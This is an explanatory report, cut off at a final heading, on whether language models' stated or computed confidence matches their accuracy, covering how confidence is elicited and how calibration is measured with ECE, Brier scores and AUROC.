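# Does a language model's confidence track its accuracy? Calibration on probability and set-membership questions

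## What does it mean for a model's confidence to match its accuracy?

When a language model answers a question, it can also state the probability that its answer is right, which is its confidence. Its accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. A model is calibrated if the two match, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, as are 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid.

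### From next-word prediction to a probability

A language model computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for". A model with a four-word vocabulary might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real vocabularies are far larger.

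A neural network first uses the text so far to give each token a score, which can be positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The four words above have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49, so the first word's probability is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or about 0.44. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats both steps. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77 and "your" has 0.17.

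Picking can mean always taking the most probable token. More often it means sampling, a random draw in which each token's chance equals its probability, so that over a hundred runs "all" would follow about 44 times. A setting called temperature changes the odds of the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's book, works out the effect on the same four words:

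| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Temperature changes how spread out the probabilities are, but not how the words rank or what the model learned in training. To use such a probability as a confidence, one therefore has to know the temperature used. The probabilities the model learned are those at temperature 1.

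A token probability also measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, rather than how likely an answer is to be correct. After the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. But it may also give substantial probability to "The", as the start of a full sentence. This lowers the probability of "Charles" without implying any doubt that Darwin wrote the book. The problem is smaller when the answer has to be a single token, such as "yes" or "B", which is one reason researchers like yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

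### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers train language models in stages, and models from different stages can differ in calibration. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.82 if that probability was 0.44 and 2.53 if it was 0.08. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that received the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued in English, with the dog crossing the road.

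Instruction tuning fixes this by training the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment usually comes next. People or another model pick the better of two responses, and training makes the preferred one more probable. Researchers commonly call the result an instruction-tuned or chat model. To make a reasoning model, developers add training on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, and reward the model for reaching the correct answer after working through the problem in writing. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models that lets researchers compare these stages directly. The family includes a base model and a "Think" model trained from it, both in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

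Commercial models no longer divide neatly into reasoning models and chat models. Michael and colleagues could still sort eleven models from 2024 and 2025 into five reasoning models and six chat models, but in GPT-5.4 reasoning is a setting that runs from "none" to "xhigh", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5, a change that Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists among those that can break existing code. Researchers have also lost some access to the models. OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request for GPT-5.4 asks for token probabilities or sets a temperature while reasoning is on. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models.

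### The definition, and why it needs many answers

In symbols, a model is calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the share of right answers among those with confidence *p*, and the equation has to hold at 60% and 95% as well as at 80%. The equation applies to anything that can succeed or fail. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses it for robots that turn camera images and spoken or written commands into movements. A robot should complete the task in 80% of the trials where its confidence is 80%.

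Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence. If it is calibrated, eight will be right on average. But even a perfectly calibrated model gets exactly eight of ten independent questions right only about 30% of the time, and it gets six or fewer right about 12% of the time. A test of calibration therefore needs many more than ten answers.

A single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. It is either right or wrong, so its accuracy is 100% or 0% and cannot match a confidence of, say, 80%. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence is not by itself evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model gets about one in five such answers wrong.

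Calibration also depends on which answers we pool. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) defines it relative to a particular distribution of questions and answers, and stresses how much depends on that choice. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, each with 80% confidence. Fifty of the questions are easy, and it gets 48 right; fifty are hard, and it gets 32 right. Over the full hundred it gets 80 right and looks perfectly calibrated. On the hard questions alone, its accuracy is 64%, so it is overconfident by 16 percentage points (average confidence minus average accuracy). Summary figures such as the expected calibration error, an average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score, an average of squared errors, also depend on the questions.

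Users rely on confidence when they decide whether to check an answer. If confidence doesn't match accuracy, Michael and colleagues argue, users may trust faulty answers or doubt good ones. Software also relies on confidence, usually by comparing it with a fixed threshold. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses confidence to decide when to pass a question from one model to another, and also to clean data. The right threshold depends on how much a wrong action loses compared with what a right one gains. Suppose a right action gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, the expected gain is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 90%. If the model is overconfident and its answers above that threshold are right only 70% of the time, each action loses 2 units on average (0.7 − 2.7), but the program keeps acting because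 the model's stated confidence is still above 90%.

### Questions about chances and questions about sets

A probability question asks for the chance of something. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked models for the chance of rain, fog and other weather on a random day in England in 2025. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that takes the true chances from US life tables. The model gets a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It predicts the age at death, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

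In a probability question, a model's confidence is easy to confuse with its answer, because the answer can itself be a probability. If a model gives a 30% chance of rain, one day's weather can't make it wrong, because the figure has to match a frequency. Where no table supplies that frequency, researchers can use outcomes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) states the condition for binary events: the event should happen in a fraction *p* of the cases to which the model gives probability *p*.

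A set-membership question asks whether an item belongs to a listed set or to a category. Whether Norway is in the European Union can be checked against the list of members. Whether a tomato is a fruit depends on whether a botanist or a cook defines the category, so some category questions have no agreed answer against which to judge a model. Models can learn categories from ordinary text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model can learn that dahlias are flowers from a sentence whose writer is surrounded by flowers, "with roses, dahlias, and peonies". The answer to a set-membership question is yes or no, and confidence is the probability that this answer is right.

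The two kinds of question rest on the same mathematics, because probability theory treats an event as a set of cases. Picture a room of 100 people. Ten of them are bank tellers, and three of those ten are also activists. Pick someone at random. The chance of a teller is 10 in 100, or 10%, and the chance of a teller who is an activist is 3 in 100, or 3%. The second figure cannot be the larger one, whatever the room looks like, since every teller who is an activist is already among the tellers. In general, the cases in which both A and B hold are a subset of the cases in which A holds, and a subset cannot have more members than the set that contains it. Hence

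P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and likewise P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The same rule follows from multiplication. P(A and B) equals P(A) times the share of A-cases in which B also holds, here 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. That share is never more than 1, so P(A and B) is never more than P(A). If nine of the ten tellers were activists, P(A and B) would be 9%, and it would reach 10% only if all ten were. Judging "A and B" more probable than A, or than B, is the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists documented in people long before anyone looked for it in language models.

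### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

The conjunction rule is one requirement of a third property, coherence, which means that a model's probabilities for related statements obey the rules of probability. A model can have any one of accuracy, calibration and coherence while lacking another, although the three are easy to confuse.

A model can be accurate without being calibrated. If it answers 95 of 100 questions correctly but gives its confidence as 60% every time, its confidence is 35 points too low.

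A model can also be calibrated without being accurate. If it guesses at random on true/false questions and gives each answer 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated because half its answers are right, but the answers are useless. A more accurate model can be calibrated by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn about this case, in which confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. That separation is called resolution, and a user who wants to know which answers to check needs it as well as calibration.

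Zhu and Griffiths illustrate coherence without calibration with a fair coin to which someone assigns a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 100%. They are still poorly calibrated, since heads will come up about half the time over many tosses.

Less obviously, a model can be calibrated without being coherent. For example, two bent coins are tossed equally often, and coin X lands heads 60% of the time while coin Y lands heads 40% of the time. A model gives heads a 50% chance on either coin, which matches how often heads comes up across all the tosses. It gives tails 40% on X and 60% on Y, which are the true frequencies. All these probabilities are calibrated, yet heads and tails add up to 90% for coin X and 110% for coin Y. The calibration test doesn't detect this because it pools the two coins, while coherence depends on the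 probabilities the model gives for each coin. If the model had given the true frequencies for each coin separately, the sums would have been 100%. Zhu and Griffiths point out more generally that probabilities that perfectly match true frequencies are always coherent, but coherent probabilities don't necessarily match true frequencies.

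## How do you get a confidence figure out of a language model?

Researchers get a confidence figure in four main ways. They read the token probability of the answer, ask the model to judge whether its own answer is true, ask it to state its confidence as a number, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. They can use all four on the question "Is a tomato a fruit?", counting the botanist's answer, yes, as correct.

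| Method | What becomes the number | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of "yes" as the next token | Token probabilities | One short run |
| Probability of "True" | Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | Token probabilities | One extra short run |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | Text only | A few extra tokens |
| Sampled agreement | Share of repeated answers that agree | Text only, with random sampling | One full run per sample |

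### Token probability

We ask the model "Is a tomato a fruit? Answer yes or no" and look at its probabilities for the next token. Suppose "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.15. The remaining 0.25 belongs to other tokens, such as "Botanically". We drop those tokens and rescale the two remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which gives "yes" a confidence of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%.

The rescaled figure doesn't show how much probability we dropped. If "yes" had only 0.060 and "no" 0.015, rescaling would still give 80%, even though the model was very unlikely to answer with either word. Some of the probability of "no" may also come from the cook's meaning of "fruit" rather than from doubt about botany.

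A harder problem is that one answer can have many wordings. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, so we have to add their probabilities. With longer answers, we can't list all the wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of the first US president, where "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right and split the probability. They solved this by showing the model a list of lettered options and comparing only the probabilities of the letters. In this format, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions.

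When a model answers with a letter, it may favour a particular letter or position whatever the option says. Suppose "yes" gets 85% as option A but 65% as option B. Averaging over both orders of the options gives 75%, but requires a second run. Kadavath and colleagues also found that when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", their models chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse.

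If an answer has several tokens, you have to combine their probabilities into one figure. Multiplying them penalises long answers. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean, which would be 0.9 for any number of such tokens.

The method also can't be used when a company withholds the probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 when reasoning is on. Partial access is also common. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a commercial model that returns probabilities for only its 20 highest-scoring tokens. If "no" isn't among them, we know only that its probability is no higher than the twentieth token's.

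### The probability of "True"

One method has the model first answer the question, for example with "Yes, a tomato is a fruit". The model then gets a second prompt containing the question and this proposed answer, and must choose whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. Kadavath and colleagues named this measure P(True).

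The judgment is a single letter, so the wording and length of the original answer no longer matter. The model also judges whether the answer is correct, not how likely the text is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the sentence is false.

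But models have trouble judging their own answers, because a wrong answer that a model has just produced is usually one it rates as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it much better. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer code. The figure can also depend on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's or the user's, an effect that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines.

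### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask: "Is a tomato a fruit? Give your answer and the probability that it is correct." If the model writes "Yes, 95%", a program extracts 95% as the confidence figure. This works with any model that produces text. However, the model produces "95" by predicting tokens, as it does all other text, and nothing in the procedure ties that number to the probability of "yes".

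There are several ways to ask a model for its confidence. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) compares asking for a single number with two alternatives. In one, the model lists two candidate answers with a probability for each. In the other, it spreads 100% over all the candidates, with "None of the above" for whatever is left. The paper tests these alternatives because a model asked for one number can concentrate on the answer it already prefers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

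The confidence figures that language models state tend to be high. In the models that Xiong and colleagues tested, most were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In the extreme case, GPT-4 worked through a set of school mathematics problems step by step and gave 100% for every answer. It got 93.6% of them right, so its average confidence was only 6.4 percentage points too high. But because the figure was the same for every answer, it could not help identify the wrong ones.

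Token probabilities, where available, can spread out such a pile. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a prompt that ends in "0.", so that the next token is a digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 stands for 0.85 and 9 for 0.95. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85, or 0.92, instead of the 0.95 that the written digit 9 alone would give.

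Stated confidence also changes with the form of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* varied the scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, 0 to 10) and the word ("probability" or "confidence"), and larger models gave more stable figures than smaller ones. Kim and Kang tested how much the number depends on the answer by giving five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters an answer and letting them write only the probability. On average, the correct answer got just 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one. In 46% of the pairs the two got the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. Spelling had a larger effect on trivia questions, where the dataset's standard form of a correct answer got 11.4 points more than another accepted form.

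### Sampled agreement

We can also ask the question ten times with random sampling. If eight answers are "yes" and two are "no", the confidence in "yes" is 80%. In general,

confidence = (number of sampled answers that agree with the chosen answer) / (number of samples).

To count free-text answers, you have to decide which ones mean the same thing. "Yes", "It is" and "Botanically speaking, it's a fruit" all count as the same answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used a second language model to make these decisions. Different wordings of an answer then add to the same total instead of splitting it.

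For a one-token answer without reasoning, agreement among samples at temperature 1 is only a noisy estimate of the token probability. If "yes" has a true probability of 80%, ten samples typically miss it by about 13 points and a hundred by about 4. At temperature 0.5, a model that says "yes" 80% of the time at temperature 1 says it 94% of the time (0.8² divided by 0.8² + 0.2²), so agreement rises even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same. Researchers can't control this on a service that ignores temperature settings, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

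Ten samples take ten times the computation of one, which is a lot when each answer includes long reasoning. The main weakness is that samples can agree on a wrong answer. If a model has learned that tomatoes are vegetables and therefore not fruits, it may answer "no" all ten times when asked whether a tomato is a fruit. Its confidence would then be 100%, and drawing more samples would not reveal the mistake.

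### Early comparisons, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked mainly with base models and had full access to their token probabilities. Besides measuring P(True), they trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Models trained on trivia made well-calibrated predictions on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated ones on other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming.

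By 2023 the most widely used models were chat models, and many of their developers didn't release token probabilities. Tian and colleagues therefore tested whether stated confidence could take their place in ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2. They called the alternative the model's probability, but estimated it from ten samples, so it was really sampled agreement. For ChatGPT they found the following expected calibration errors (lower is better):

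| Method | Trivia (TriviaQA) | School science (SciQ) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One answer with a stated probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated confidence did best on all three sets, and asking for four guesses improved it further. Tian and colleagues compare this improvement to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. An exception was Claude 1 on the science questions, where its single stated probabilities had a larger error (0.265) than its sampled agreement (0.216).

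A month later Xiong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, a single stated confidence scored 0.548, while agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.927. On professional law questions the gain was much smaller, from 0.522 to 0.656. Sampling more than a handful of answers added little.

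The kind of question probably explains much of the disagreement. A model that makes a mistake in a calculation is likely to make a different one next time, so its wrong answers vary and agreement drops. If it learned a misconception from the training text, it gives the same wrong answer each time. Tian and colleagues used factual questions, including a set built around misconceptions, while Xiong and colleagues found their largest gain in arithmetic.

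### Why written reasoning inflates token probabilities

Suppose a model is asked whether a tomato is a fruit, and it reasons before answering: "A tomato develops from the ovary of a flower and contains seeds, so botanically it is a fruit. Answer:". The next token is now almost certain to be "yes", because the reasoning already contains the answer. A token probability of 99% here mostly shows that the answer fits the reasoning. If the reasoning had wrongly concluded "so it is not a fruit", the probability of "no" would be just as high.

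We read P(answer | question, reasoning), but we want P(answer | question), which averages over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written. Suppose eight out of ten lines of reasoning lead to "yes" and two to "no", and the model ends each one with 99% on the answer it reached. The average probability of "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 79%, but any single run shows 99% for its own answer. Sampled agreement estimates the 79% because the model writes new reasoning for each sample.

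Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect in models that take images as well as text. They scored each kind of confidence by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 64% with the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL to 80% with a version trained to reason. The score for token probabilities fell from 0.43 to 0.01, while the score for sampled agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.77. When the task was naming pet breeds, reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and the score for sampled agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.22.

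To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions for which the written reasoning contained the final answer. They replaced every mention of the answer with a placeholder and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The score of the token probabilities rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 they had without reasoning. Hiding an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so most of the gain came from removing the answer. The length of the reasoning wasn't the cause, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence.

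*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after the point where they would already have given their final answer, so stopping the reasoning a little early would not avoid the problem.

### Three kinds of confidence on a closed set of answers

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compares several kinds of confidence in 29 models. Of these, 21 predict the next token, like the models described so far. The other eight, including BERT, are masked models, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The test has 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, each with a fixed list of possible answers. The researchers insert each answer into a sentence, compute the probability of the whole sentence, and rescale these probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the list. For the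 tomato, the sentences might be "A tomato is a fruit" and "A tomato is a grain".

The simplest confidence figure is the rescaled probability of the top answer. The margin subtracts the runner-up's probability from that, so 80% against 20% becomes 60%. A third figure averages the confidence over five phrasings of each fact, counting a phrasing as zero if it produced an answer other than the chosen one. The table gives the calibration error for five of the models, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of equal size.

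| Model | Accuracy | Top answer, one phrasing | Margin | Average over five phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54% | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| OPT 6.7B | 43% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| BERT base | 18% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |

With a single phrasing, the models were overconfident, and the masked models were much more so. Averaging over phrasings gave the lowest Brier score for all 25 models whose scores Kissling and colleagues list. Counting how many phrasings agreed did far worse than averaging. For Qwen3.5 9B, the Brier score was 0.155 with a single phrasing, 0.153 with counting and 0.095 with averaging.

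Part of this improvement comes simply from lowering the confidence figures. The margin is never larger than the top probability, so using it brings any overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy, even if the margin carries no new information. Averaging also lowers the figure whenever phrasings disagree. When they do, Kissling and colleagues keep the answer given with the lowest confidence, so the averaged figures cover a partly different set of answers from the single-phrasing ones, and the two Brier scores aren't strictly comparable.

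The number of options also affected calibration. For next-token models with fewer than a billion parameters, the calibration error fell clearly as the list grew, because confidence dropped faster than accuracy. The effect was weaker in larger next-token models and in masked models. For Qwen3.5 4B and BERT base, the error rose at first because accuracy dropped faster than confidence. In both groups, the error levelled off after 15 to 20 options. A result from a four-option test may therefore not hold for a longer list.

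For the third kind of confidence, which they call linguistic, the researchers added words such as "possibly" or "certainly" to the sentences and computed the probabilities again. This differs from stated confidence because they didn't ask the models how sure they were. Adding "possibly" reduced overconfidence fairly consistently, while "I'm 0% confident that" had weaker and more variable effects. In two instruction-tuned Gemma models, "certainly" also reduced overconfidence, when it should have done the opposite.

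### One estimate or several

Asking a model for several estimates in a single reply takes less compute than sampling it repeatedly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this method in November 2026. One question concerned a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and the model had to estimate the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the single answer. Unlike repeated samples, the five estimates are not independent, because the earlier ones are part of the model's input when it generates the later ones.

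Jhang first looked at known biases in judgment, with 45 tests fixed in advance across five model set-ups. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked for its probability. Using five estimates instead of one did harm, moving the model's answers about 10 points further from 100%.

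A later experiment used four other models and problems with exact answers. Some problems combine a base rate with new evidence. For instance, if 10% of people have a condition and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result means a 50% chance of having it. Others ask for the overall rate in a mixture of two groups. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

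| Request | Base rate and evidence | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Short written calculation, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates helped on the two-group problems but hurt on the base-rate problems. When the prompt also asked for a weight on each estimate, most of the benefit on the two-group problems came from one model, Gemma 4, and the average benefit disappeared without it. A short calculation did better on both kinds of problem. Asking for weights raised the error on the base-rate problems by 2.75 points. The request itself caused the increase, since using or ignoring the weights when averaging the finished estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points.

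Jhang found a small gain in one other case, questions with three options of which exactly one is true. The average error was 7.40 points when the model gave three probabilities freely and they were rescaled afterwards, compared with 8.67 when the prompt required them to add up to 100%. Tian and colleagues asked for four competing answers to a question, whereas Jhang asked for five estimates for a single statement.

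### When two methods give different numbers

For the same "yes", a model might have a token probability of 80%, a P(True) of 65% and a stated confidence of 95%. The three figures measure different things, so they can differ without contradiction, and none of them is the model's one true confidence. The token probability is how likely "yes" is to come next, P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it judges the finished answer, and the stated confidence is the number it writes when asked.

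Even a single method gives different numbers for the same answer when the prompt changes. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The instruction to give only a short answer caused most of the change in how token probability compared with stated confidence. Without that instruction, a model may well start with a full sentence, which leaves less probability for the bare answer.

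The change also altered how the answers ranked by confidence. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so on average the prompt determined which method looked better. The better method clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kim and Kang therefore recommend reading token probabilities, and setting any threshold, under the prompt that will be used. A program that acts only above 70%, for example, would treat the same answers quite differently under the two prompts.

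Two methods can give different confidence figures for the same answer and both be calibrated. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right. One method gives every answer 70%. Another gives 95% to half of the answers, including the one about the tomato, and 45% to the rest, and the model is right on 95% of the first half and 45% of the second. Both methods are calibrated, but only the second has any resolution, because it gives higher figures to the answers that are more likely to be right.

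## How is a calibration curve built, and how can it mislead?

To draw a calibration curve, we sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
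| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |

Accuracy equals confidence along the plot's diagonal. This curve's 60% point lies on the diagonal and its 90% point lies below it, so the model is overconfident when its stated confidence is 90%. A point above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. Over all 100 answers, average confidence is 78% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%) and accuracy is 69%, so the model is overconfident by 9 percentage points.

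Most models use more than two levels of confidence, so researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, called bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made this the usual method for neural networks, although it cites a version of the plot from 1983. The paper compared a small image-recognition network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on pictures from 100 categories. The newer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one. The paper attributes the larger error to training, which can keep lowering a large network's penalty by raising its confidence after it already gets nearly all the training pictures right.

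### Expected calibration error

The calibration error that Guo and colleagues reported is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and the sum runs over all bins. In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. It equals the overconfidence because neither group is underconfident. An underconfident group would add to the ECE but subtract from the overconfidence, so a report needs both figures. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.15 here), for uses where the worst case matters most.

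### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between each confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81. At 60%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The mean squared error for the 100 answers is therefore (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36) / 100, or 0.222.

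*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a way to split this score into three parts, an idea that goes back to work on weather forecasts in the 1970s:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome variance

- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy: 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.0135.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy: 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.69)² = 0.0054.
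- Outcome variance depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139.

The result is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222. Nearly all of it is outcome variance, which makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, the baseline in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026). A model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% is just as well calibrated and twice as accurate, yet it scores 0.25, which is worse. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a model that had largely failed at Chinese got good Brier scores because it gave low confidence to mostly wrong answers.

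*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the miscalibration part of the Brier score over the ECE because it requires no choice of bins. The example needs no bins because confidence takes only two values. But if every answer had a different confidence value, we would have to group or smooth the answers to estimate the accuracy at each value.

### The same confidence for every answer

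Suppose the model says 69% every time. The ECE is then zero. The Brier score also improves, to 0.2139, because the change removes 0.0135 of miscalibration and only 0.0054 of resolution. That was all the resolution the model had, however, so it would be better to keep the two groups and replace 90% with 75%:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.58 |
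| 69% for every answer | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |
| 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The last column, AUROC, measures how often a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which make 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. The AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58. If every answer had the same confidence, every pair would be tied and the AUROC would be 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't detect miscalibration, just as the ECE can't detect a lack of resolution.

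Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant on an image-recognition model with 85% accuracy. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images and used that figure as its confidence on 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than with any of the established corrections they tested. But the Brier score, computed over all 1,000 image categories, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. Unlike the model in the example, this one had a lot of resolution, and the constant removed it. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers report little besides accuracy and ECE. The constant would have ranked first on those two measures alone.

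They recommend adding a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score, which uses squared error, is proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Stating 90% or 50% gives 0.25. Without squaring, exaggerating would improve the score, because the expected error would be 0.42 for stating 70% but 0.30 for stating 100%. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also proper, but a single wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes it infinite.

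### Errors in two groups that cancel

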